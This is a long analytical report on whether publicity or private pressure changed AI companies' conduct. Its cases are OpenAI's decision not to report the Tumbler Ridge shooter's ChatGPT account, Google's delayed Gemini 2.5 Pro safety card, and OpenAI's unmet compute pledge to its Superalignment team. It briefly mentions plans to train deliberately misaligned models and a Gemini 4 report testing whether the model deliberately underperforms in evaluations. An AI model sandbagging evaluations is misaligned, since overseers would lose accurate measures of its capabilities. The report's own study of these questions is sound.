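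At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, more than 26% of votes supported a shareholder proposal asking the company to report on how well it checks whether customers use its technology to abuse human rights. Shareholders have filed the proposal again for the meeting on 8 December 2026, and Microsoft's board has recommended voting against it. The filers' combined holdings are more than $300 million, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

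## The ChatGPT account OpenAI staff flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had been describing gun violence to the chatbot. Some employees who discussed the account wanted to tell the police, but the company decided not to. On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. The Wall Street Journal reported the internal debate ten days later, and within another week OpenAI promised the Canadian government several changes.

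These employees wanted OpenAI to report one user, whereas the Microsoft campaigners wanted their company to give up a line of business. Nobody outside the company knew the OpenAI employees had asked. The killings alone would have put great pressure on OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how much the news of the debate added.

### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company's automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken its usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case. In a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said a referral required "an imminent and credible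 risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the activity did not appear to show one.

The evidence about the debate is weaker because the Journal relied on anonymous sources, as Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* pointed out. Those sources said about a dozen employees had discussed whether to call the police. Other outlets' summaries differ on who made the decision. The Decoder wrote that management decided against calling, while Fortune (2026) gave the impression that the dozen employees decided themselves, which would mean that some of them lost an argument with colleagues rather than had a warning rejected by leaders. A later Journal report, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, supports The Decoder's account, though it comes from the same newspaper as the original story.

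People suing OpenAI over the shooting have made stronger claims. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. One complaint makes the claim that they were overruled "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

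Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had apologised for the exit agreements in 2024, denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department both report to him. In his statement to Bond, he did not address whether the investigators had recommended a report.

The plaintiffs have also given different numbers of employees. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* describes an early lawsuit alleging that 12 monitoring staff judged the threat serious. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that by November the plaintiffs were referring to two employees who had reviewed the account. The safest reading is that at least some staff urged OpenAI to make a report, and that the company considered doing so and refused.

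Staff also disagreed about the general rule for when OpenAI should contact the police. According to Mint's summary, employees from the investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met in summer 2025 and went through about ten cases to work it out. The company was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year. The investigators wanted many more, while the legal team argued for more user privacy, reportedly echoing views Sam Altman had expressed internally.

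OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to role-play an attack on his own school, although he had uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees were not aware of any later violence by him. If the anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI's leaders knew months before Tumbler Ridge that their own investigators thought the threshold for reporting users was too high.

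### Sixteen days in February 2026

The RCMP confirmed to Global News that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban, and told the police about that too. The public learned about the first account on Friday 20 February, when the Journal published its report and OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral.

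Evan Solomon, the AI minister, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. After the meeting on 24 February, he said the company had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that if OpenAI did not change its practices very quickly, the government would make the changes itself. The Logic reported that ministers were prepared to use two forthcoming bills, on privacy and online harms.

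In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible", because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. She said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new rules if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and closer links to local sources of help for people in distress.

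In early March, Solomon also asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). After they spoke, Solomon said OpenAI would review old cases under its new standards and report them to the RCMP where appropriate. When BetaKit checked with the company, a spokesperson described other steps but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

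### When did the referral rule change?

O'Leary dated the most important change to before the shooting, writing that OpenAI had brought in the outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago". If so, neither the killings nor the Journal's reporting caused the looser rule. The investigators' arguments in summer 2025 may have caused it. In that case, a private concern led to a substantive change, though too late for Tumbler Ridge.

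That date is uncertain. It is unclear from the letter which parts of the new protocol were in force before February, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked when it had made the changes. On 20 February, CityNews and Global News reported that the company had defended its threshold, but neither mentioned that it had since relaxed it. Four days later, the ministers left a meeting about OpenAI's safety protocols believing they had seen nothing substantial. OpenAI may have told them about the looser criteria, and they may not have counted an existing change as new. It may also have announced the changes as finished while still working them out.

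An early date would raise a different problem for OpenAI. If it had already adopted rules under which it would have reported the June account to the police, it could have applied them to the relatively few violent accounts it had recently banned. Solomon later requested roughly that kind of search, but nothing OpenAI has said suggests that it made one before the shooting.

Outsiders also cannot read the rule. In an April blog post, the company wrote that it notifies the police when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", nearly the same words it had used to explain why it made no report in 2025. The change O'Leary described is therefore in how reviewers interpret those words. Comparing a yearly count of referrals with the earlier 15 to 30 would be a better way to test whether that interpretation has changed.

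### The event and its publicity

O'Leary's letter came only sixteen days after the shooting, and the press report and the ministers' demands both came in between. With the exit agreements, press reports turned a quiet contractual dispute into a crisis, whereas here the catastrophe had already happened before the press report. If the Journal had described the same internal debate in autumn 2025, before anyone had died, many readers would probably have thought that OpenAI had acted reasonably by closing a disturbing account and leaving a teenager's family alone.

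O'Leary wrote that the ministers had asked for the direct police contacts OpenAI promised, so government pressure explains that promise. The promise to catch returning users responds to the attacker's second account, which OpenAI found without a journalist's help once it knew the attacker's name. The government proposed the review of old cases, and OpenAI has not clearly accepted it.

Publicity probably mattered most because it brought in the ministers. In the ten days before the news report, OpenAI knew about its own decision and shared information with the police, but announced no change to its rules. Six days after the report, it made a list of commitments. This timing suggests that publicity sped up the changes. But ten days is a very short time for a company to rewrite a policy, particularly during a murder investigation, and the police already had the information. The facts would probably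 have come out eventually through the investigation or a lawsuit, even if no employee had spoken to a reporter.

It is even harder to separate the effect of publicity about the staff's objections from the effect of publicity about the account. The ministers mainly complained that OpenAI had seen warning signs and not passed them on, a complaint they could have made even if every employee had agreed with the decision. The news that some employees had argued for reporting the account made the company look worse, because it showed that someone had recognised the danger at the time, but there is no way to know whether the federal government would have been gentler without it.

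Lawsuits cannot explain the February promises, because the first was filed on 9 March, by the parents of a badly wounded girl, according to Associated Press (2026). Altman apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. The apology did not change how the company handles such accounts, and by then he was under too many pressures for it to be credited to any one of them.

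### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI's case for a high reporting threshold is that it protects people who would be reported wrongly. It said that reporting too readily can distress a young person and their family, for example when police arrive unannounced, and raises privacy concerns. People who expect to be reported to the police may also stop confiding in chatbots, including some who could have been talked out of violence.

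The number of users makes this argument stronger. O'Leary put it in the hundreds of millions. If, for illustration, one person in 100,000 wrote something about violence that would alarm a reviewer, that would be 3,000 people among 300 million users. That is at least a hundred times as many as OpenAI was referring in a year, and nearly all of them would be writing fiction, venting or playing a game. Reporting the Texas teenager might have harmed him for no benefit, although the absence of known violence so far is weak evidence that he was never dangerous.

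But the investigators wanted to report more of the cases that trained staff had already examined and found worrying, and the rate of false alarms should be much lower among those than among everyone who writes something dark. A missed attack can also kill many people, which is far worse than the fright and occasional danger that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

The shooting came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have applied its "imminent" standard correctly in June 2025. If so, the standard was badly suited to the risk, because someone can be seriously dangerous long before they have chosen a day. O'Leary came close to conceding this when she explained that the criteria no longer depended on a user discussing target, means and timing.

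Banning the account without telling anyone also had a drawback that the privacy argument leaves out. OpenAI lost track of the user, but she kept using ChatGPT because the company failed to recognise her when she came back. The ban therefore did little to protect anyone, whether or not OpenAI should have told the police.

Critics outside the company disagree about the remedy. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) that companies should be more open about what they do rather than report more users to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest technology law clinic, was more concerned that nobody had told the companies what they must do. It pointed out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what a company should do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. Tim Marple, who worked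 on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, the year before the June decision, told Bond that only people who profit from the safety systems are examining them. His account is better evidence of how the team works than of what happened in this case.

Geist's and CIPPIC's proposals are compatible. A legal threshold would take the decision away from a company with a commercial interest in its users' trust, and published figures would show whether the threshold was producing too many false alarms. Either would also have given the employees who objected in June a firmer basis for their objection than their own judgement.

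### What OpenAI argues in court

Thirty people who had been present at the shooting sued OpenAI in September, and British Columbia sued later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Sharma (2026), the province's attorney general, complained that the company's commitments had not led to meaningful action for the people most affected. Her complaint was about help for the victims, so it does not show that OpenAI had failed to change its referral rules.

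In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. Infobae reported that the company argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. Its lawyers wrote that a California duty to protect third parties does not apply because neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They added that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

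OpenAI can deny that the law required a report in 2025 and still choose to make such reports now without contradicting itself. But if it wins on this point, the looser reporting criteria will remain a voluntary policy that it can tighten again, unless Canada or another government makes them law.

OpenAI has separately argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes the company as saying that much of the evidence about what caused the shooting is there, including police officers, mental health providers and school officials. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, so a warning from OpenAI might not have changed what they did. That possibility matters much more for whether OpenAI is liable than for whether it should have listened to its staff.

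The messages would help show whether the employees who wanted to call the police had good grounds, but OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full account history sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, has asked the judge to open the records, and she is due to hear that request on 17 December 2026.

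## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, by many accounts the most capable AI model then available, without publishing a model card. It published a short card 22 days later and a much fuller one on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international promise.

Anyone could see that Google's model card was missing, and critics complained publicly within days. By contrast, the public learned of OpenAI's debate about the Tumbler Ridge account only because someone talked to a newspaper. None of the published accounts of Google's case describes an earlier private complaint, so the case is evidence about the effect of publicity, but not about whether Google would have ignored a private request.

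### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

Within days of the release, *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. The newsletter's writer had asked Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, for comment and received no reply before publication.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a report because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, she said such releases let Google collect feedback from a limited rollout, and that it would publish a model card at the production launch. But Google had already opened the model to all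 of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google had still not published the card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that the company appeared to have broken several promises by omitting it. They had also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had examined the model, but the spokesperson's statement did not answer the question. The UK institute is a government body that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, and developers choose whether to give it access.

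Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Fortune reported that it was six pages long, while TIME reported eight. The card compared the model with an older one on automated tests of how often each broke content rules, and acknowledged that the new model's refusals could sound "preachy". It gave no results on whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

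Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that he suspected Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, and perhaps still had not. He said another possible explanation was that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until all its users had the model. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

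On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that contained results on dangerous capabilities. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, reported that the model had reached none of the critical levels but had crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google said it was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards in response. People had been using the model for at least a month before outsiders learned that it had crossed this threshold.

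The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted eight pages on these severe risks in the longer card and half a page on external evaluations. Google mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. It said it was reporting "solely on internal evaluations" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google left open-ended tests of chemical risks to the outside testers instead of its own experts. Readers could see the model's scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions, but not any expert's conclusions about chemical risks.

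Google made the finished model generally available on 17 June and published a longer technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family that month. At the end of June PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. The group complained that even the later reports did not name the outside testers or state whether any government had taken part.

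PauseAI's members then emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter, which the group's UK branch published on 29 August. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) lists the letter's three requests: that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name the agencies and firms that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

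Google DeepMind answered part of the third request when TIME asked. It said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also confirmed that the institute received the model only after its release.

### What Google had promised

Google and other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. They agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", meaning models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were to include safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, and findings on dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. Transformer reasonably treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as within scope, because Google had advertised it as state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks.

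Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. (TIME and Nolan both misdate the summit to February.) The signatories promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised to be open about their risk assessments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

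Two other Seoul commitments are important for the letter. In Commitment I, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". In Commitment VIII, they agreed to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing those risks. No country enforced the commitments by law.

### Whether Google broke its word

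Neither promise to report includes a deadline, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices closely, argued that Google had therefore not necessarily broken either one. He added that Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were doing far worse at publishing test results. He also thought public release was a poor moment to demand disclosure, because he believed most of the risk comes from how companies use their models internally.

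He is right about the wording. But if the promise sets no time limit, a company could keep it by publishing a report years later, when the model is obsolete. A defender of the letter replied that people naturally understand such a promise to mean a report in time to be useful, and that a company that wanted two extra months could have said so when it signed. This is a good argument about what governments thought they were being promised. Still, within five weeks Google had published most of what the White House text called for, which is a much smaller failure than publishing nothing. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025.

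PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* relies less on the delay. It argues that Google violated the spirit of Commitment I because its first report came weeks after the release and mentioned no external testing, and that Google explicitly violated Commitment VIII by not stating whether governments were involved, even after reporters asked directly.

The charge under Commitment VIII is harder to answer. Google could have explained the UK institute's role in one sentence, and it had no obvious security reason to keep the role secret, since it told TIME about it in August. After a defender of the letter pointed him to PauseAI's analysis, Stein-Perlman accepted that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but said that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular commitments.

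Google denied any breach. It told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked its models, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". That was literally true, but most readers would have assumed that the institute checked the model before its release. Google did not say when the three private firms received the model. Some critics have inferred that nobody outside the company tested it before 25 March, which is plausible but unproven.

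Google's two cards also leave it unclear when Google finished its own tests. In the first, Google listed its tests for dangerous capabilities among evaluations "held prior to release". By 9 May it had removed that phrase and explained instead that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may only have been tidying the card, which by then covered two versions of the model. But the new text is also consistent with Bankston's suspicion that some of the tests were unfinished on the day of release. If they were, Google relied on Gemini 2.0's results when Gemini 2.5 was about to cross an alert threshold, and Commitment I becomes a more serious problem for Google. Neither card includes the dates of the tests, which would settle the question.

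### No private complaint on record

PauseAI's timeline begins with the release and then covers what Google told the press. It mentions no letter, meeting or other private contact with the company. TIME and Fortune also do not report that any of the lawmakers wrote to Google before signing, though some may have done so without telling anyone.

The UK institute is the most likely source of a private complaint, because it had tested earlier Gemini models and had an interest in getting this one before the public did. Its staff could have asked Google for earlier access, and Google could have refused or been slow. But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, so it would have had good reason to keep such a disagreement quiet.

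Reporters' questions were the closest thing to private concerns in this case, though they carried the threat of publicity, as they did at Meta. Google ignored one writer, promised Fortune a report, and did not answer the question about government testers. This is fair evidence that Google could resist mild publicity for months on a point it preferred not to discuss. It does not show how Google would have treated the same question from someone who did not plan to publish the answer.

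No account has emerged of Google staff objecting to the release internally, though some may have. Transformer quoted a Wired article from the same week, which reported that several Google product reviewers had quit because they felt the company had not fully addressed their concerns about various launches. Wired also reported that Google's trust and safety teams added roles after these complaints, but neither claim concerns the missing model card.

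### What the criticism changed

The June technical report is the weakest evidence that publicity made a difference. Google had already written in its first model card that it would publish one such report for each model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and it did. The finished version came out only in June, so Nolan was wrong to write that the report appeared months after the full version. It appeared months after the March release.

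Google had also said at the top of the 16 April model card that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", and it added the results 12 days later. Bankston's criticism appeared the day after that card, so it cannot have caused the promise. It might have led Google to publish the results sooner or to make the new section longer.

Publicity more plausibly explains the first card. Doshi had told TechCrunch that Google would publish a card at the production launch, but it arrived two months before general release and one week after Fortune's article. However, Google had also begun to call the model a "preview" instead of an experiment, and may have thought a preview needed a card. On 2 April, before Fortune published anything, the spokesperson had described the report as forthcoming. By then Transformer had criticised the company and at least one reporter was asking questions, so even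 this promise could have been a response to them.

Google DeepMind's web page *Model cards* gives dates of 15 April 2025 for the Gemini 2.0 Flash card and 10 April for the Flash-Lite card, both for older models. Google was therefore working on several cards in the same week, either because the criticism had embarrassed it into clearing a backlog or because it had already planned to do so. The page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote.

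The footnote supports Doshi's explanation, because it suggests that Google already treated experimental models as exempt and did not invent the excuse in April. It also shows a flaw in the exemption, which would have let Google keep Gemini 2.5 Pro in its experimental stage indefinitely and never publish a model card.

The clearest effect of publicity was Google's disclosure about outside testers. Google had published nothing about the UK institute's involvement for five months, and disclosed it only when TIME was about to report the lawmakers' letter. The disclosure closely matched one of the lawmakers' complaints, and no planned publication explains the timing. The gain was small, because Google gave the names to TIME but did not agree to include them in future reports or accept either of the other two requests.

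### Gemini 3 and the new laws

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card is dated 18 November 2025, the day of the model's release. The blogger thezvi credited Google with releasing the card and safety results with the model instead of a month later. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) notes that it includes more essential information than previous cards.

Google published the results on severe risks in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to the report, Google ran its full set of early-warning tests on the new model rather than relying on its predecessor's results. Google also now assesses these risks for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, wording that leaves less room to exempt experimental releases. Outside testers had worked on an earlier, similar version of the model. The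 report summarises their findings from the chemical and biological tests, which the Gemini 2.5 card had not done.

But Google still called the testers only "third party evaluator(s)". Three weeks later, Google's post *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who had tested models including Gemini 3. It also announced a wider research agreement with the institute. Google had said when it launched Gemini 3 that it gave the institute early access. If it did, then within three months of the letter it had corrected the failure that most embarrassed it in August.

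The lawmakers' letter may have contributed to these improvements, but the law had also changed. The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce what the Act calls "systemic risk". An accompanying code of practice, which Google signed, explains how they can comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on each such model, normally by the time they put it on the market.

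Google seems to have had this code in mind when it wrote its Gemini 3 report. The report uses the code's terms "systemic risk assessment", "risk acceptance criteria" and "safety margin", none of which appeared in the Gemini 2.5 card. European law therefore probably did more than the letter to shape what Google wrote. The law explains less of what Google chose to publish, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The full report goes to the regulator in confidence. This channel is private, but companies have to use it, and the regulator can impose fines under the Act from August 2026.

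California's SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, comes closer to what Google's critics wanted. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to name the evaluators. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which were Stein-Perlman's main worry.

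A 22-day delay like the one in 2025 would probably be illegal under this law. The law does not count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could try to describe an experimental release that way, but it would have a hard time persuading a court that it had offered a model to hundreds of millions of people mainly to evaluate it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for Google, so the law's force depends heavily on whether the company minds being seen to break it.

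When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, SB 53 was a California bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Legislators added publication requirements in July 2025, after the missing model card had drawn criticism, so the episode may have influenced them. Critics did use it to argue for legislation. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

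### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its flagship model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google first gave access to trusted cyber security specialists because the model was skilled at finding software flaws. Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for getting access to models before release. In April 2025, by contrast, it had not told reporters whether a government had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro.

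Google's safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon are far longer than those of 2025. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the accompanying safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, work with other third parties, and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. thezvi welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough context to interpret them, and sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

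The timing is harder to judge than it was for Gemini 3. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement. The model card's latest date is the same day, but Google may have published an earlier version, since its list shows only the most recent update. Google could also say that the specialists were early testers and that the real release came later. The lawmakers had asked it to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and a restricted trial would not meet that definition. Under SB 53, the answer depends instead on whether the specialists received Argon mainly to evaluate it or to use it in their own work.

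## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to put a fifth of the computing power it had secured into research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this research, but repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors, according to people familiar with the team. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained publicly about the shortage of computing power, and Fortune reported a few days later that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised amount.

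Unlike Google's missing model card, which anyone could notice, the way OpenAI divided up its processors was visible only to people inside the company. Outsiders learned of the shortfall because insiders talked, and they still can't check whether OpenAI has made up the shortfall.

### The wording of the promise

AI developers call computing power "compute", which in practice means time on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). A company needs these chips both to train models and to run them for customers, so its researchers compete with its product teams for chip time.

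*Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement, shows why alignment researchers would want so much computing power. Existing methods rely on people to judge what an AI system does, and OpenAI did not expect people to be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work on alignment. To get there, it would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search models automatically for problematic behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. All of this involves training or running models, which takes computing power. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

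OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". On the natural reading, this meant 20% of what OpenAI had bought or reserved by 5 July 2023, the date of the announcement, excluding anything it acquired later. That limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post ran the story under a headline about a mission that would use up a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Leike left the limit out of a tweet saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured, and "secured" could include capacity it had contracted for but not yet received.

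The schedule was unclear even to the team. A source told Fortune that nobody had ever explained whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, 20% in each year would give the team 80 unit-years over four years, while 5% a year would give it only 20.

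OpenAI would have had some reason to hold most of the compute back until the end, because it had to build its automated researcher before it could scale it up. But it hoped to solve the core problems by the end of the four years, and compute that arrived in the final year would have come too late for many of the experiments leading up to that.

OpenAI was also inconsistent about who would receive the compute. Near the top of the announcement, it introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence and devoted the compute to "this effort". Further down, it devoted the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second passage, OpenAI could split the compute among several teams and still keep its word, as long as they were working on that problem. OpenAI described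 the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and reducing risks such as misuse and bias.

The announcement lists Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, as its authors, so its vague wording appeared under the names of two people who would depend on the promise. They may not have been free to set the terms of such an expensive commitment.

### Two percentages with different bases

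In April 2026 The New Yorker published an article about Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to passages from it that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the Superalignment team said its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute.

OpenAI may have delivered more than a tenth of its pledge, because the promised 20% was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas the four people described a share of the company's compute, presumably at some point during the team's existence. If OpenAI started with 100 units, it owed alignment 20. If its total then grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be only 2% of the new total, and a team with 2% of the company's compute would have received everything OpenAI had promised.

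| Growth in total compute since July 2023 | The pledged 20% as a share of the new total | 1–2% of the new total as a share of the 2023 base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1–2% |
| Twofold | 10% | 2–4% |
| Fivefold | 4% | 5–10% |
| Tenfold | 2% | 10–20% |

Even the higher estimate would meet the pledge in full only if OpenAI's compute had grown tenfold in the about ten months the team existed. If the total doubled, the team had between a tenth and a fifth of what OpenAI had promised. Kahn's evidence is more direct because all his sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, the base used in the pledge. They said the team never got anything close to 20% of it.

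A researcher on the team told The New Yorker that most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Older chips generally do less work in an hour, so a count of processors would overstate the team's computing power. OpenAI never promised new chips, and its pledge covered a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which was bound to age. But a fair share of that compute would not have come mostly from the worst chips.

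### Requests for more processors

OpenAI reassessed the Superalignment team's compute budget every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPU capacity for new projects. Kahn reported that the team's regular budget was far less than promised and that senior people routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and others helped make the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

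These requests reached people who could act on them, as some of Shane Jones's reports at Microsoft may not have, and they concerned something the company had already promised in public. But requests for processors are routine at AI companies, and other teams' requests must sometimes have failed too. An executive could have refused each of the alignment requests on its merits without ever deciding to break the pledge.

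Leike's complaint to Murati is harder to explain that way. According to the New Yorker passages, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, one of OpenAI's most senior executives told him privately that the company could not keep a promise it still held out publicly. OpenAI had not overlooked his concern or disputed his numbers.

thezvi objects most strongly to this part of the story, since OpenAI had proposed the 20% itself and people had acted on it. Leike told the magazine that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that OpenAI gained something from the announcement whether or not it delivered the compute. thezvi also heads his discussion "Superalignment Was Always Fake". That goes too far, because the team ran experiments and published results, and OpenAI could have announced the number sincerely in July and later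 found that it could not afford it.

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments over compute. The boardroom fight might therefore explain some of the refusals better than any view about safety. One source, however, said the problems had been there from the start. If so, OpenAI was already falling short while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was there to argue for the team.

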